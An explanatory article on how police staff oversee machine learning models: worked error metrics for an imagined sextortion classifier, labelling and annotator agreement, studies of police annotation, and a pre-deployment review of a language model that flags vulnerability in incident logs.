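# Human review and manual annotation as oversight of police machine learning models

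## What does it mean for people to oversee a police machine learning model?

Police forces hold more reports, images and video than their staff can read or watch, and many now use machine learning to sort the material. A machine learning model is a program whose rules come from examples. People judge a set of items, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs resemble their judgements. A UK government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists digital evidence, facial recognition, non-emergency calls and crime classification among the promising uses. Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in the open Algorithm Register. Its *Police* page covers fingerprint comparison, roadside cameras that detect drivers holding a phone, and a forecast of crime by neighbourhood that the police no longer use.

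Human oversight is the work people do to check and correct police machine learning models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. In policing, much of this work falls to domain staff, meaning the officers, investigators, analysts and control-room staff who know the job that a model supports.

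The example here is an imagined model that flags crime reports that may concern sextortion, a form of blackmail in which someone threatens to spread a victim's sexual images. AP's *Dutch police launch campaign to find and offer help to victims* (2026) describes a real investigation into the abuse of more than 50 girls and women, aged 13 to 20, in at least six countries, after someone tricked them into sharing explicit pictures. Reports of this crime are hard to gather because they are filed under different headings, such as extortion, grooming or online harassment. The Dutch police have used a model for this task since November 2024, according to Algorithm Register's *Sextortion Classifier*, but the figures below are for the imagined model.

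### Measuring the model's mistakes

The imagined model reads the text of a report and produces a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output becomes a flag, meaning a mark that brings the report to a person's attention. Suppose that 100,000 reports come in, of which 1,000 truly concern sextortion, and that the model produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
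|---|---|---|---|
| About sextortion | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not about sextortion | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant reports that the model flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant reports that it flags, here 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are relevant, here 900 of 5,850, or 15.4%.

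The last figure, which surprises most people at first, results from the rarity of the crime. Irrelevant reports outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1, so a model that finds nine in ten relevant reports and wrongly flags only one in twenty of the others still produces more than five false flags for every correct one.

Accuracy, the share of all reports that the model sorts correctly, hides this. It is 94.95% here, but a useless model that never flags anything would score 99%, because 99,000 of the reports are irrelevant. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance that is now under review. If 90% of emails are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message. Google advises developers not to rely on accuracy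 when one class is much rarer than the other.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose a higher threshold cuts recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%. The model would then produce 700 correct flags and 990 false ones, and precision would rise to 41.4%. Staff would have 3,960 fewer irrelevant reports to read, but 200 more sextortion reports would go unflagged. Choosing the threshold requires a judgment about how to weigh investigators' time against victims whom nobody contacts, and people who know the work are better placed to make it than people who know only the model.

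All of these figures depend on somebody knowing which 1,000 reports are relevant. The answers treated as correct when people score a model are its ground truth. One can stipulate them in an imagined example, but in a police force they come from people who read reports and gave their opinion. The ICO contrasts a tool for detecting tumours, which developers can test against known patient outcomes, with a tool for spotting offensive posts, where no such outcome exists and a high accuracy score may only mean that the tool reproduces the average opinion of its labellers. Sextortion lies somewhere between the two. A threat to publish pictures unless the victim pays is a clear case, but two experienced detectives could disagree in good faith about a former partner who hints at old photographs during a custody dispute.

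### Five points where people act

People begin to influence the model before it exists, by defining the category and labelling examples. Domain staff decide whether the category includes the hint in the custody dispute, or an email from a stranger who falsely claims to have webcam footage. They then read past reports and record a judgement on each, which is called annotation or labelling. In the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, the regulator asks organisations to write down their labelling rules, train the labellers and have a way to settle disagreements over unusual cases. It also suggests that several people label the same items independently and compare the results. If the labellers decide that threats without a demand for money don't belong in the category, the model will tend to miss such threats, and a test against the same labels will count each miss as correct.

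Before the model goes into use, staff review its outputs on a test sample that developers keep separate from the training examples. *Embed* (2025), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, divides testing into two stages. Alpha tests run the tool on historical data to establish that it works technically, and beta tests try it in a real operational setting. The force should also ask whether the tool works better than existing methods or gives it a new capability, and send the tool back for redesign or drop it if it does neither. The ICO recommends setting the sampling method, sample size and minimum success criteria in a test plan, and suggests running the system in "ghost mode", where it produces outputs that nobody relies on. The sample for the sextortion model has to include reports that the model did not flag, because without them staff can calculate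 precision but not recall.

In daily use, an investigator reads each flagged report and decides what to do. The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025) require a person to make the final decision wherever the use of a data-driven technology could affect individuals, groups or communities. At five minutes a report, the model cuts reading time from over 8,300 hours for all 100,000 reports to about 490 for the 5,850 it flags. But the investigator spends most of those 490 hours on reports unrelated to sextortion, and has to stay alert for the roughly one in six or seven that involves it. The ICO's *Human review* calls for reviewers to have a manageable caseload, adequate training, enough time for each task and the authority to challenge the system's output.

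Developers can also use the investigator's conclusions to improve the model. Someone who opens a flag and finds an ordinary quarrel over a debt can mark it as irrelevant, and the developers can add that judgement to the training examples. According to Algorithm Register's *Text classification for undermining themes*, Dutch police staff supply such judgements for a model that sorts reports about organised crime's reach into legitimate business and government, and the police retrain the model regularly. The ICO warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce new errors into a system, so it wants organisations to log each decision to override an output, with the reasons, and to let a second person re-examine it.

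Finally, people need to monitor the model over time. A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the data or the meaning of a category changes. This is called drift. For example, offenders might switch from real photographs to fabricated ones, and victims would then describe the crime in words that weren't in the training examples. College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises forces to appoint a product manager who watches for drift, and to set limits that trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee when the model breaches them. The College of Policing adds that someone senior must have the power to halt the tool.

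The monitor's choice of figure matters a good deal, because precision can rise without the model improving. If the number of sextortion reports doubles to 2,000 in 100,000 while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the model produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, and precision rises from 15.4% to 26.9%. Precision rises only because there is more sextortion to find, and the number of missed reports doubles to 200.

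### Judging an output and judging the model

People often call all of this "human in the loop". The glossary in the College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025) to data-driven technologies defines the phrase as combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making, which covers almost any arrangement that involves a person. The phrase is more useful in a stricter sense, where a person must judge a model's output before it has an effect. Even that sense covers two jobs that need different information.

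An investigator who opens a flagged report judges one output of the model. They decide whether the report concerns sextortion by reading it and perhaps calling the victim. Judging the model means deciding how often it is wrong, on which kinds of report, and whether the force should keep using it. The evidence for this is a collection of cases with people's recorded conclusions about each.

Investigators can do the first job well thousands of times without doing the second. If they check all 5,850 flags perfectly and someone counts the results, the force learns that the model's precision is 15.4%, but it learns nothing about recall. The 100 missed reports are among the 94,150 that no investigator opened, about one in every 940, and only a deliberate search of unflagged reports would find them. If nobody counts the results, the force does not learn the precision either, although each investigator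 will have a vague sense that most flags are false alarms.

Recent research on oversight similarly separates monitoring a whole system from reviewing its individual outputs. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which one person monitors a system's technical functions in aggregate, while medical professionals evaluate the individual outputs that require their knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system that transcribes what applicants say and evaluates them, and whose transcription errors may harm some applicants more than others. A real-time overseer can ignore the evaluation and assess an applicant independently. Systemic overseers can warn the other overseers and stop the evaluation module altogether. Compliance overseers can do the same and also propose remedies for unfairness. An assessor who sees one garbled transcript can help that applicant,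 but has to compare many transcripts to find a pattern in the errors.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further and reserves the term "human oversight" for people who stand outside the normal chain of decisions and can step in without taking part in every one, a position known as "human on the loop". On that view, a force could require an investigator to approve every flag and still have no oversight if the investigator rubber-stamps them. The EDPS uses the term more broadly and puts most weight on whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both accounts hold that having a person in the process is not enough, and under either definition an investigator who reviews only flagged reports cannot see the 100 that were missed.

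### Who the reviewers are

Domain staff can tell what a report means. They recognise the phrases that blackmailers use, and they know that a colleague in a hurry may have filed a threat under the wrong heading. But they usually see only the cases that reach their desk. Data scientists can calculate error rates across all the cases, change the threshold and retrain the model, but they depend on domain staff to tell them which flags were wrong. The College of Policing recommends a working group of domain staff, data scientists, and legal and data protection experts, and suggests considering independent members from universities and civil society.

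Domain staff also work for the organisation whose tool they are checking. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, which is difficult for a junior investigator in a ranked service. Ethics committees have more distance from the force. They consider whether it should use a tool and on what conditions, but they do not read the 5,850 flagged reports. They generally advise, and senior leaders decide.

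Outside auditors see even less of the daily work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of covert powers by UK public authorities, lists questions they can ask in its *AI Assessment Framework*: how good the labels are, which statistical measures the developers used and why, and whether the use of the model balances the impact of false positives and false negatives. An auditor can ask these questions without investigative expertise, but the answers depend on judgements that domain staff made. England and Wales are adding a national body, PoliceAI, which will test models and publish a registry of those in operational use. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, PoliceAI will not rule on whether using a tool is ethical or make operational decisions based on outputs; each force's chief officers remain responsible for both.

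The effort that police forces and regulators put into these arrangements rests on two claims. The first is that human review keeps models accurate, because people catch errors before deployment, notice drift and supply corrections. The second is that it protects the people affected, because someone with judgement checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. Review can do one without the other. If investigators reject all 4,950 false flags, the people named in those reports receive no further attention, but the model will keep producing such flags at the same rate if nobody records the rejections. Corrections that improve next year's model do nothing for the victims in the 100 reports missed this year. Neither claim holds automatically, and the EDPS cautions that adding a person to the process "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

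## How do police staff turn their judgements into training data?

In supervised learning, developers fit a model to labels that people have assigned. The model uses many adjustable numbers to compute a score for each labelled report. The training procedure compares that score with the label, which is 1 for sextortion and 0 for anything else. If the score is 0.2 and the label is 1, the procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the score. After many passes through the labelled reports, the scores come close to the labels, and the developers hope they will also be right for unlabelled reports.

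Most developers start with a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. Such a model already treats "photos" and "pictures" as close in meaning, so it needs fewer police examples. A 2026 article by CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, describes a typical case. Researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled versions of the short incident descriptions that officers type, so that it could fill gaps in police records. Training took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. The model picked out the right value in more than four out of five cases. It did worse on values that were rare in the training examples, and it mostly confused categories with similar meanings. Most of the effort in building a model like this goes into labelling the examples rather than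 running the training.

### From a category to a labelled example

Labelling begins with a choice of categories, which depends on what the force wants to do with the results. Tollenaar, Rokven and colleagues (2019), in *Predictieve textmining in politieregistraties* (predictive text mining in police records), built a classifier to estimate how much online crime the Dutch police's incident database contained in 2016. They chose eight offence types, of which three were attacks on computers, such as hacking and ransomware, and five were older offences that people now also commit online, such as stalking and identity fraud. In an estimate of volume, a report that the model wrongly counts can cancel out one that it wrongly leaves out, but a detective using the model to find victims would still miss the person in the omitted report. None of the eight categories is specific to sextortion, so a model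 trained on those labels could not separate it from other online threats.

Someone then writes a labelling guide that defines each category, gives clear examples and includes instructions for labelling difficult cases. Without a guide, each officer interprets the categories slightly differently, and the model learns a mix of those interpretations.

Examples of a rare crime are hard to collect. If 1% of reports concern sextortion, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them, which is very few for a model to learn from. Finding 500 by random sampling would mean reading about 50,000 reports, or over 4,000 hours of work at five minutes each. Staff can find examples faster by searching for words like "nudes" or "webcam" and labelling the results, but the training set then contains only reports that use those words. The search would miss a report from a frightened teenager who writes only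 that "he will send it to everyone", and the model would not be trained on examples like it. Mixing search results with randomly chosen reports reduces this problem, although almost all of the random reports will be irrelevant.

Two or more people then label some of the same reports independently, as the ICO suggests. An officer who could see a colleague's labels might agree with them only out of politeness or deference to rank.

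Annotators will disagree on some reports, and the force must settle these by taking a majority vote, letting a senior investigator rule, or having the annotators talk until they agree. In the custody dispute with the hint about old photographs, a vote between two detectives would tie, a senior investigator's ruling would reflect one person's view, and a discussion may end with the view of whoever argues best. Whichever method the force uses, the model is trained on a plain 1 or 0, which doesn't show that the label was a close call unless the developers also keep the separate answers.

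### What two Dutch models learn from

Since December 2023, the Dutch police have used their models to find reports on "undermining", their term for organised crime's reach into lawful society. According to the Algorithm Register, they adopted the models because keyword searches did not always find the right reports. The models are trained on examples of what staff found relevant. Staff still decide which reports to read and can switch the suggestions off.

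"Relevant" is a difficult label to learn from because an officer may mark a report as irrelevant for different reasons. The report may have nothing to do with undermining, it may concern undermining but be too vague to act on, or a colleague may already have the case. The model receives the same 0 in each case. The register also does not specify how the police chose the examples. If they came from the old keyword searches, which would be a natural source, reports without any of the keywords were never labelled, and the model may miss the same kinds of reports that it was supposed to help find.

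The police also keep a list of words that they exclude from the model for ethical reasons. The register doesn't reproduce the list. If it includes nationalities, the model can't use those words directly, but any bias in the officers' labels remains. For example, if officers have tended to mark reports about one immigrant community as relevant, the model can still learn that tendency from surnames, street names or types of shop.

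BEAR, which the Dutch police introduced in November 2025, helps intelligence analysts who have to read many documents quickly, for example because an arrest team needs to know whether a suspect has used a weapon before. It converts each sentence into numbers, estimates which topic the sentence belongs to, if any, and ranks the documents by importance for the analyst, who still reads the originals. According to Algorithm Register's *BEAR*, the police considered having a language model summarise the documents but decided against it because analysts need the details.

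People compiled BEAR's training data by hand, sorting sentences by topic and deliberately using no personal data. This protects the people who appear in police files, but the training sentences may not closely resemble those BEAR processes in use, because real files contain names, nicknames, addresses and half-finished notes. Sorting individual sentences also removes context. "He said he'd bring it next time" may refer to a knife or to something harmless, and the annotator would need the previous sentence to know which.

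Neither entry gives the number of annotators, how often they agreed, or how often the finished model is wrong. The BEAR entry doesn't specify whether police staff or others sorted the sentences, and both entries leave the impact assessment field empty. The police may still have done the work well, and they may have these figures in an internal file. But an outsider can't tell whether the label "relevant" reflects the settled view of an experienced team or the habits of two officers who happened to be available.

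### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. Suppose two officers read the same 1,000 reports. Each marks 50 as relevant, and 30 of those are reports they both marked.

| | Officer B: relevant | Officer B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A: relevant | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Officer A: not relevant | 20 | 930 | 950 |
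| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The officers gave the same answer on 960 reports, so their raw agreement is 96%. But two officers who each picked 50 reports blindfolded would also agree most of the time, because both would leave most reports unmarked. The chance that both mark a given report is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both leave it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together that makes 0.905. Kappa takes the agreement above this level and divides it by the most that the officers could have achieved above it:

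κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If relevant reports were common, and each officer had marked 500 of the 1,000 reports as relevant, the same 96% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.92.

There is no natural boundary between good and bad agreement values. *Global interlaboratory study* tested how consistently forensic practitioners compare pictures of faces, hands and clothing. It uses McHugh's scale, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak, 0.60 to 0.79 moderate and anything above 0.80 strong. The two officers' agreement would count as weak on this scale. The practitioners reached moderate agreement on faces and hands and weak agreement on clothing.

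At least one officer marked 70 of the reports, and both marked 30 of those, or 43%. If a model copied officer A perfectly and officer B graded it, the model would flag A's 50 reports and B would accept 30 of them, giving a precision of 60%. Recall would also be 60%, because the model would find 30 of the 50 reports B marked. More training on A's labels would not improve these figures. A force that saw them might blame the model, although the disagreement is between its own officers.

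High agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right, either. Two officers who took the same course can make the same mistake.

### How far police annotators agree

Some of the best evidence on police annotation comes from work with images of child sexual abuse, where a label can affect a criminal sentence and the search for a victim. In the UK, two analysts must agree on an image's legal category before it is confirmed in the national image database. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) had five people independently judge whether images from one closed case were indecent images of children. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national police unit on child sexual abuse. The others were two detectives and two civilian staff from a UK force, none of whom did this work in their current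 job.

The researchers compared each of the ten pairs of coders on the images both had judged, between 1,212 and 2,233 per pair. Raw agreement was high, from 87% to 95%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. The researchers counted only four pairs as acceptable against a cut-off of 0.61, though the results list one of the four at 0.60. The weakest pair agreed on 87% of all images but on only 31% of those that at least one of them had marked as indecent.

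In group discussions afterwards, the four police employees said that images of young children in plainly sexual situations were easy to classify. They struggled with images of teenagers who could have been 15 or 18, and of children without clothes in settings that might have been innocent, such as a family on a beach. One participant said she had marked borderline images as indecent "just in case they were", because she felt she would otherwise be letting the children down. She said she might have decided differently on another day.

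Agreement was much higher in a later study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021). Five analysts who classify such images every day worked on a set that the head of their unit had chosen. On 99 images, their agreement about the legal category was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people.

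Experience probably explains part of the difference, but the analysts also had an easier task. They sorted images into three grades of severity, and the published counts show that all five analysts gave every one of the 99 images one of these grades, so none of them judged any image lawful. The coders in the 2017 study had to decide which images were illegal, and this was the question they disagreed on. Rare categories lower kappa, but the three grades were about equally common in the later set, so this hardly affected the result.

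The daily analysts agreed less well on age. Their lowest and highest estimates for the same child typically differed by four to five years, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical estimates, was 0.63. All five found it harder to judge boys and children who were not white, and one suggested that this was because most of the images they see show white girls. A model trained on their labels would probably have the least reliable examples for the children who appear least often.

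One of these analysts explained that he had to be satisfied that a person was a child, and also that a jury would be confident of it. That rule is sensible for a prosecution, but it is close to the opposite of the one followed by the woman who marked borderline images just in case. Given the same picture of a girl who may be 16, he would tend to leave it out to avoid a failed prosecution, and she would tend to include it to avoid missing a victim. A labelling guide has to state which error the force would rather make, because otherwise annotators will decide for themselves and the model will learn a mixture of their rules.

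### The strain of the work

This kind of annotation is also hard on the people who do it. The coders in the 2017 study went through more than 300,000 images between them. All four police employees used the frequent sessions offered with the unit's psychologist and counsellor. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, by Strickland, Kloess and Larkin, studies people who work with the material daily, and its full title includes the phrase "you cannot unsee the darker side of life".

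Strain is reason enough to look after annotators, but it may also affect the data. Participants in Kloess and colleagues' discussions thought their resilience could influence their decisions, particularly at times of stress. A force could test this by returning some images to an annotator's queue unannounced weeks later and comparing the two answers.

Kloess and colleagues also suggested that software could in principle spare staff much of this exposure and remove personal bias from the process. The hope of reducing exposure is reasonable, but a classifier trained on the 2017 coders' labels would learn their biases and apply them consistently, including one that a coder thought might vary from day to day.

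### Whose judgement do the labels carry?

Annotators may disagree about a teenager's age, but it has a correct answer even if none of them knows it. Other police labels, such as whether an officer treated a driver with respect, have no such answer. That judgement depends partly on who is watching, and a research project in Los Angeles set out to measure how much.

*Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that aims to build models that assess how officers and drivers talk to each other, using body-camera footage of about 1,000 traffic stops by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The team recruited 44 annotators of varied age, race and gender. It made a particular effort to find former police officers, partly through the LAPD, and people who had been arrested or imprisoned, through organisations such as Homeboy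 Industries, which works with former gang members.

The annotators received a guide with definitions and examples, five hours of training, practice on public videos and advice on coping with distressing footage. Most annotation projects bring people together to resolve their differences. For the training, however, Graham and colleagues put annotators with similar backgrounds into small groups, so that people with different views would be less likely to change each other's minds. They wanted everyone to share an understanding of what "respect" means and still be free to disagree about whether a particular officer had shown it.

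The team had two or three people judge the same videos, then split the variation in their answers into a part due to the video and a part due to the annotator. The annotator made little difference on factual questions, such as whether an officer searched anyone, but a large difference on questions about respect and how threatened someone felt, sometimes accounting for as much of the variation as the video or more.

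Graham and colleagues take this as support for recruiting people from different backgrounds, but the support is indirect. The calculation shows that individuals differ, and some of that difference could be habit, with one person giving fours where another gives threes. It doesn't show that former officers as a group see something that other people miss.

*The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, a companion paper by Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), tests the group differences directly, using 1,362 annotations with ratings from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful). Former police rated officers about half a point higher than residents with neither a police background nor a record of arrest or imprisonment, and people who had been arrested or imprisoned rated officers higher by almost exactly the same amount. Former police also rated drivers about 0.8 points higher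 than the unaffiliated residents did. The annotators' age, gender and race made no significant difference.

The researchers had not expected former prisoners to be kinder to the police than other residents were. But only two of the 27 annotators in this analysis had been arrested or imprisoned, while 20 were unaffiliated residents and five had a police background. Those two produced 190 annotations, enough to learn how they see traffic stops, but very weak evidence of how former prisoners in Los Angeles see them. With so few annotators, the absence of an effect for race or age is similarly weak evidence.

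### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Golazizian and colleagues handled such disagreement by keeping every rating attached to a description of the person who gave it. The standard approach, averaging the ratings or taking a vote, would mostly reproduce the views of the unaffiliated residents in a pool like this one. The researchers fine-tuned an open language model on transcripts of the stops, added the annotator's group, age, race and gender to each transcript, and trained the model to predict that person's rating and written reasons. A user can then submit the same stop several times, with a different kind of observer each time, and compare the answers.

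After fine-tuning, the model's predicted ratings of officers differed from the annotators' real ratings by an average of 0.35 points for the two people with a record of arrest or prison, 0.57 for the unaffiliated residents and 0.74 for former police. The model did best on the smallest group, probably because two people's habits are easier to imitate than twenty people's. A second round of training taught the model to prefer good explanations over poor ones. This brought its explanations slightly closer to the annotators' but left the overall rating error about the same.

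The researchers tested the model on stops it had not seen, but they divided the data by conversation, so the same pool of annotators labelled both the training and test stops. The results therefore support the claim that the model can imitate the annotators whose labels it was trained on. They don't show whether it could predict the reaction of a former prisoner outside that pool, which a police department would need if it wants to know how the public sees its officers. The model also works from transcripts alone, so it misses tone of voice and gesture, which can turn a polite sentence into an insult.

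### Police labels and public labels

There are good reasons to have police staff do the labelling. Many categories come from criminal law or investigative practice, and an outsider would need months to learn them. Much of the material is also confidential. In Los Angeles, the annotators had to work at LAPD headquarters because the footage could not leave the building. Hiring outsiders is expensive as well. Graham and colleagues put the annotators' wages at about $600,000, or roughly $600 per stop, and think that capturing the city's diversity properly would take hundreds of annotators.

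Their argument for including the public is that if a tool is supposed to hold officers to account, the people officers answer to should have a say in what counts as good conduct. Police departments buy the tools and control the footage, so companies have a strong incentive to build what departments want. Labels from officers alone would measure only whether the police approve of how officers behave.

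Expertise may not make people better at judging age from pictures. Kloess and colleagues cite an experiment by Cattaneo and colleagues (2009), who showed medical specialists and laypeople pictures of adult women from legal pornography sites and asked whether the women were under 18. Both groups did badly, and the specialists did no better than the laypeople.

The Los Angeles figures suggest that a force could divide annotation work by type of question. A force gains little by paying for a varied pool of annotators when all kinds of annotators give nearly the same answer, as they do on whether a search took place. But if it uses only its own staff for questions whose answers depend on the observer, the labels will reflect the staff's point of view, even if the force didn't intend that.

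The undermining classifier is hard to place because "relevant" mixes the two. An officer may know from experience that a barber shop with no customers and a large turnover is worth checking, while a neighbour may know that the owner cuts hair at a nursing home. A force cannot show confidential reports to outsiders, but it could show them the labelling guide, the list of excluded words and a set of invented borderline cases, and ask how they would label the cases. The force would still have the final say. Researchers in Los Angeles consulted residents much more extensively, but they too made the final design decisions themselves, and they could see the footage they used only with the LAPD's permission.

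## What can a review before deployment show about a model's quality?

Before a force relies on a model, people can compare its outputs with their own judgement on a sample of cases to estimate how often it will be wrong. Relins and Birks (2026) did this in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, with a model that searches police incident logs for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They wanted a firmer figure for the share of police work that involves vulnerable people, which officers have estimated at between 40% and 75%. A force testing a similar tool would follow much the same steps, although this study was done for research and not to prepare for a launch.

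### How the model produced its labels

The logs covered 2,977 incidents over three months in one area of a non-metropolitan UK force. Control-room operators and officers type them while events unfold, so they contain a lot of shorthand. The researchers checked a list of common words for anything that could identify a person, and the force removed every word that wasn't on the list, about 7% of the text. The secure computer could only run a small model on short texts, so the researchers split the longer logs, giving 3,850 segments in total.

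The researchers used a version of Llama 3, an open language model. It did not follow their instructions reliably at first, so they fine-tuned it on 10,000 worked examples. A larger commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the examples from reports published by the Boston police, and nobody labelled them by hand. People therefore exercised judgement mainly in the final review and in writing the model's instructions (prompts), which the researchers revised whenever they saw the model repeat a mistake.

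For each of the four conditions, the model picks out up to two passages that might be evidence and grades them. A language model's output is partly random, so the same text can receive different grades on different runs. The researchers therefore ran every segment five times per condition. They labelled a segment "no evidence" if at least three runs found no evidence and at most one found strong evidence. They labelled it "strong evidence" if at least three runs found strong evidence and at most one found no evidence. They labelled all other segments "uncertain".

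### What the reviewer found

One person then reviewed 250 segments for all four conditions. No second person judged the same segments, so the results measure the model's agreement with a single reviewer. Relins and Birks do not describe this reviewer as police staff. The reviewer saw the model's label for each segment and agreed with it, raised it, lowered it, or rejected the evidence as irrelevant. The table shows how many labels the reviewer upheld.

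| | No evidence | Uncertain | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

The model was good at recognising logs that contained no evidence of a condition. The reviewer upheld more than 96% of its "no evidence" labels for every condition. Its "strong" labels were also reliable, except for substance misuse, where the reviewer lowered 13 of 34 and rejected another five. The model had treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem, or confused alcohol with illegal drugs. Most of the "uncertain" labels were wrong. For example, the model took a hospital visit as a sign of mental ill health and a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness.

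The researchers chose the mix of segments on purpose, because a purely random sample of 250 would have contained about four strong homelessness labels, which is too few to judge. They took 40 segments in which no run had found evidence of any condition and about 25 per condition with four or five votes for strong evidence, then filled the rest of the sample with uncertain ones. They drew at random only within these groups.

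However, agreement within such a sample doesn't show how well the model performs on ordinary logs. The reviewer upheld 82% of the homelessness labels in the sample, which was full of difficult cases. Weighting each kind of label by how often the model used it raises the figure to about 93%.

### Correcting the count

The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 380 of the 2,977 incidents, or 12.8%. The review makes it possible to correct this figure. Of the 50 uncertain labels that the reviewer checked, 11 stood, one deserved a stronger label and 38 deserved none. If the same proportions hold for all 292 incidents with that label, about 64 are truly uncertain, 6 contain strong evidence and 222 contain nothing relevant. The same calculation for the other labels gives this result:

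| Model's label | Incidents | Corrected: strong | Corrected: uncertain | Corrected: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 88 | 41 | 34 | 13 |
| Uncertain | 292 | 6 | 64 | 222 |
| No evidence | 2,597 | 0 | 0 | 2,597 |
| Total | 2,977 | 47 | 98 | 2,832 |

This leaves 145 incidents, or 4.9%, with some evidence. Relins and Birks obtained 5.0% with a more careful version of the method. They corrected the labels segment by segment, then gave each incident the strongest label found in any of its segments.

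They also tested how much the answer depended on which segments happened to be in the review. They drew 250 segments from the 250 reviewed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated the proportions, relabelled all 3,850 segments accordingly and counted the incidents again. They repeated this 10,000 times. The median result was 5.0%, and 95% of the results lay between 3.7% and 6.5%.

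A force that planned drug services from the uncorrected figure would expect about two and a half times as many cases as one using the corrected figure. Review reduced the share of incidents involving homelessness even more, from 9.7% to 2.9%, and the share involving alcohol dependence from 11.9% to 8.2%. For mental ill health, the raw output overstated the share of incidents with any evidence (29.4%, against 22.9% after review) but understated the share with strong evidence (12.1%, against 17.1%), because the reviewer raised 16 of the 62 uncertain labels.

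The range from 3.7% to 6.5% accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of reviewer. Relins and Birks argue that another person would have reached much the same result, because any competent reader would notice that a hotel stay isn't homelessness. They accept that lowering an uncertain label is more subjective, but think such decisions contributed less to the correction. This is doubtful, because across the four conditions the reviewer lowered 73 uncertain labels and rejected 68 as irrelevant, so the more subjective decisions made up about half. If a second reviewer had let half of the 18 lowered substance misuse labels stand, the calculation above would give 6.6%, just outside the published range, instead of 4.9%.

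An earlier study by the same researchers and a colleague suggests that readers would disagree about drugs. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024), two people without relevant expertise independently labelled 500 Boston police reports using written definitions. They disagreed on about 10% of reports for mental ill health, alcohol dependence and homelessness, but on 23.6% for substance misuse.

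### What a sample can rule out

The reviewer found no errors among 171 "no evidence" labels for homelessness. The model may still miss homelessness sometimes, but this result limits how often it is likely to. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 171 labels, one could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/171, or about 1.8%.

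That would be true if the 171 segments were a random sample of everything the model labelled "no evidence". But 131 of them were reviewed because the model had found evidence of another condition, such as drinking. They probably describe more personal trouble than the average log about a road accident, so the model's error rate on them may differ from its usual rate. Only 40 came from the large group in which the model had found nothing, and for a sample of 40 the rule gives 7.5%.

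The model labelled 2,687 incidents "no evidence" for homelessness, so even an error rate of 1.8% would mean about 47 missed cases. The corrected estimate for incidents with some evidence of homelessness is only 87, so a review that finds no errors is compatible with the model missing about a third of the cases. The published range for homelessness, 2.1% to 4.0%, does not account for this possibility, because redrawing from 171 correct labels can never produce an incorrect one.

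Rare crimes make the problem worse. The imagined sextortion model leaves 94,150 reports unflagged, 100 of which concern sextortion. Suppose that staff read 300 of the unflagged reports, chosen at random, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. They have a 73% chance of finding no missed case. In that case, by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 940 missed victims and recall as low as 49%. If they read 3,000 reports and found three missed cases, roughly the number to expect, they could be fairly confident that recall was above 79%, but this would take 250 hours. They could save time by reading more of the reports that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, as long as they accounted for this when calculating the result.

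A review can check whether a model works equally well for different groups only if it includes enough cases from each group. If a sample includes 30 reports from male victims and the model handles all 30 correctly, its error rate for men could still be 10%.

### The answers a test treats as correct

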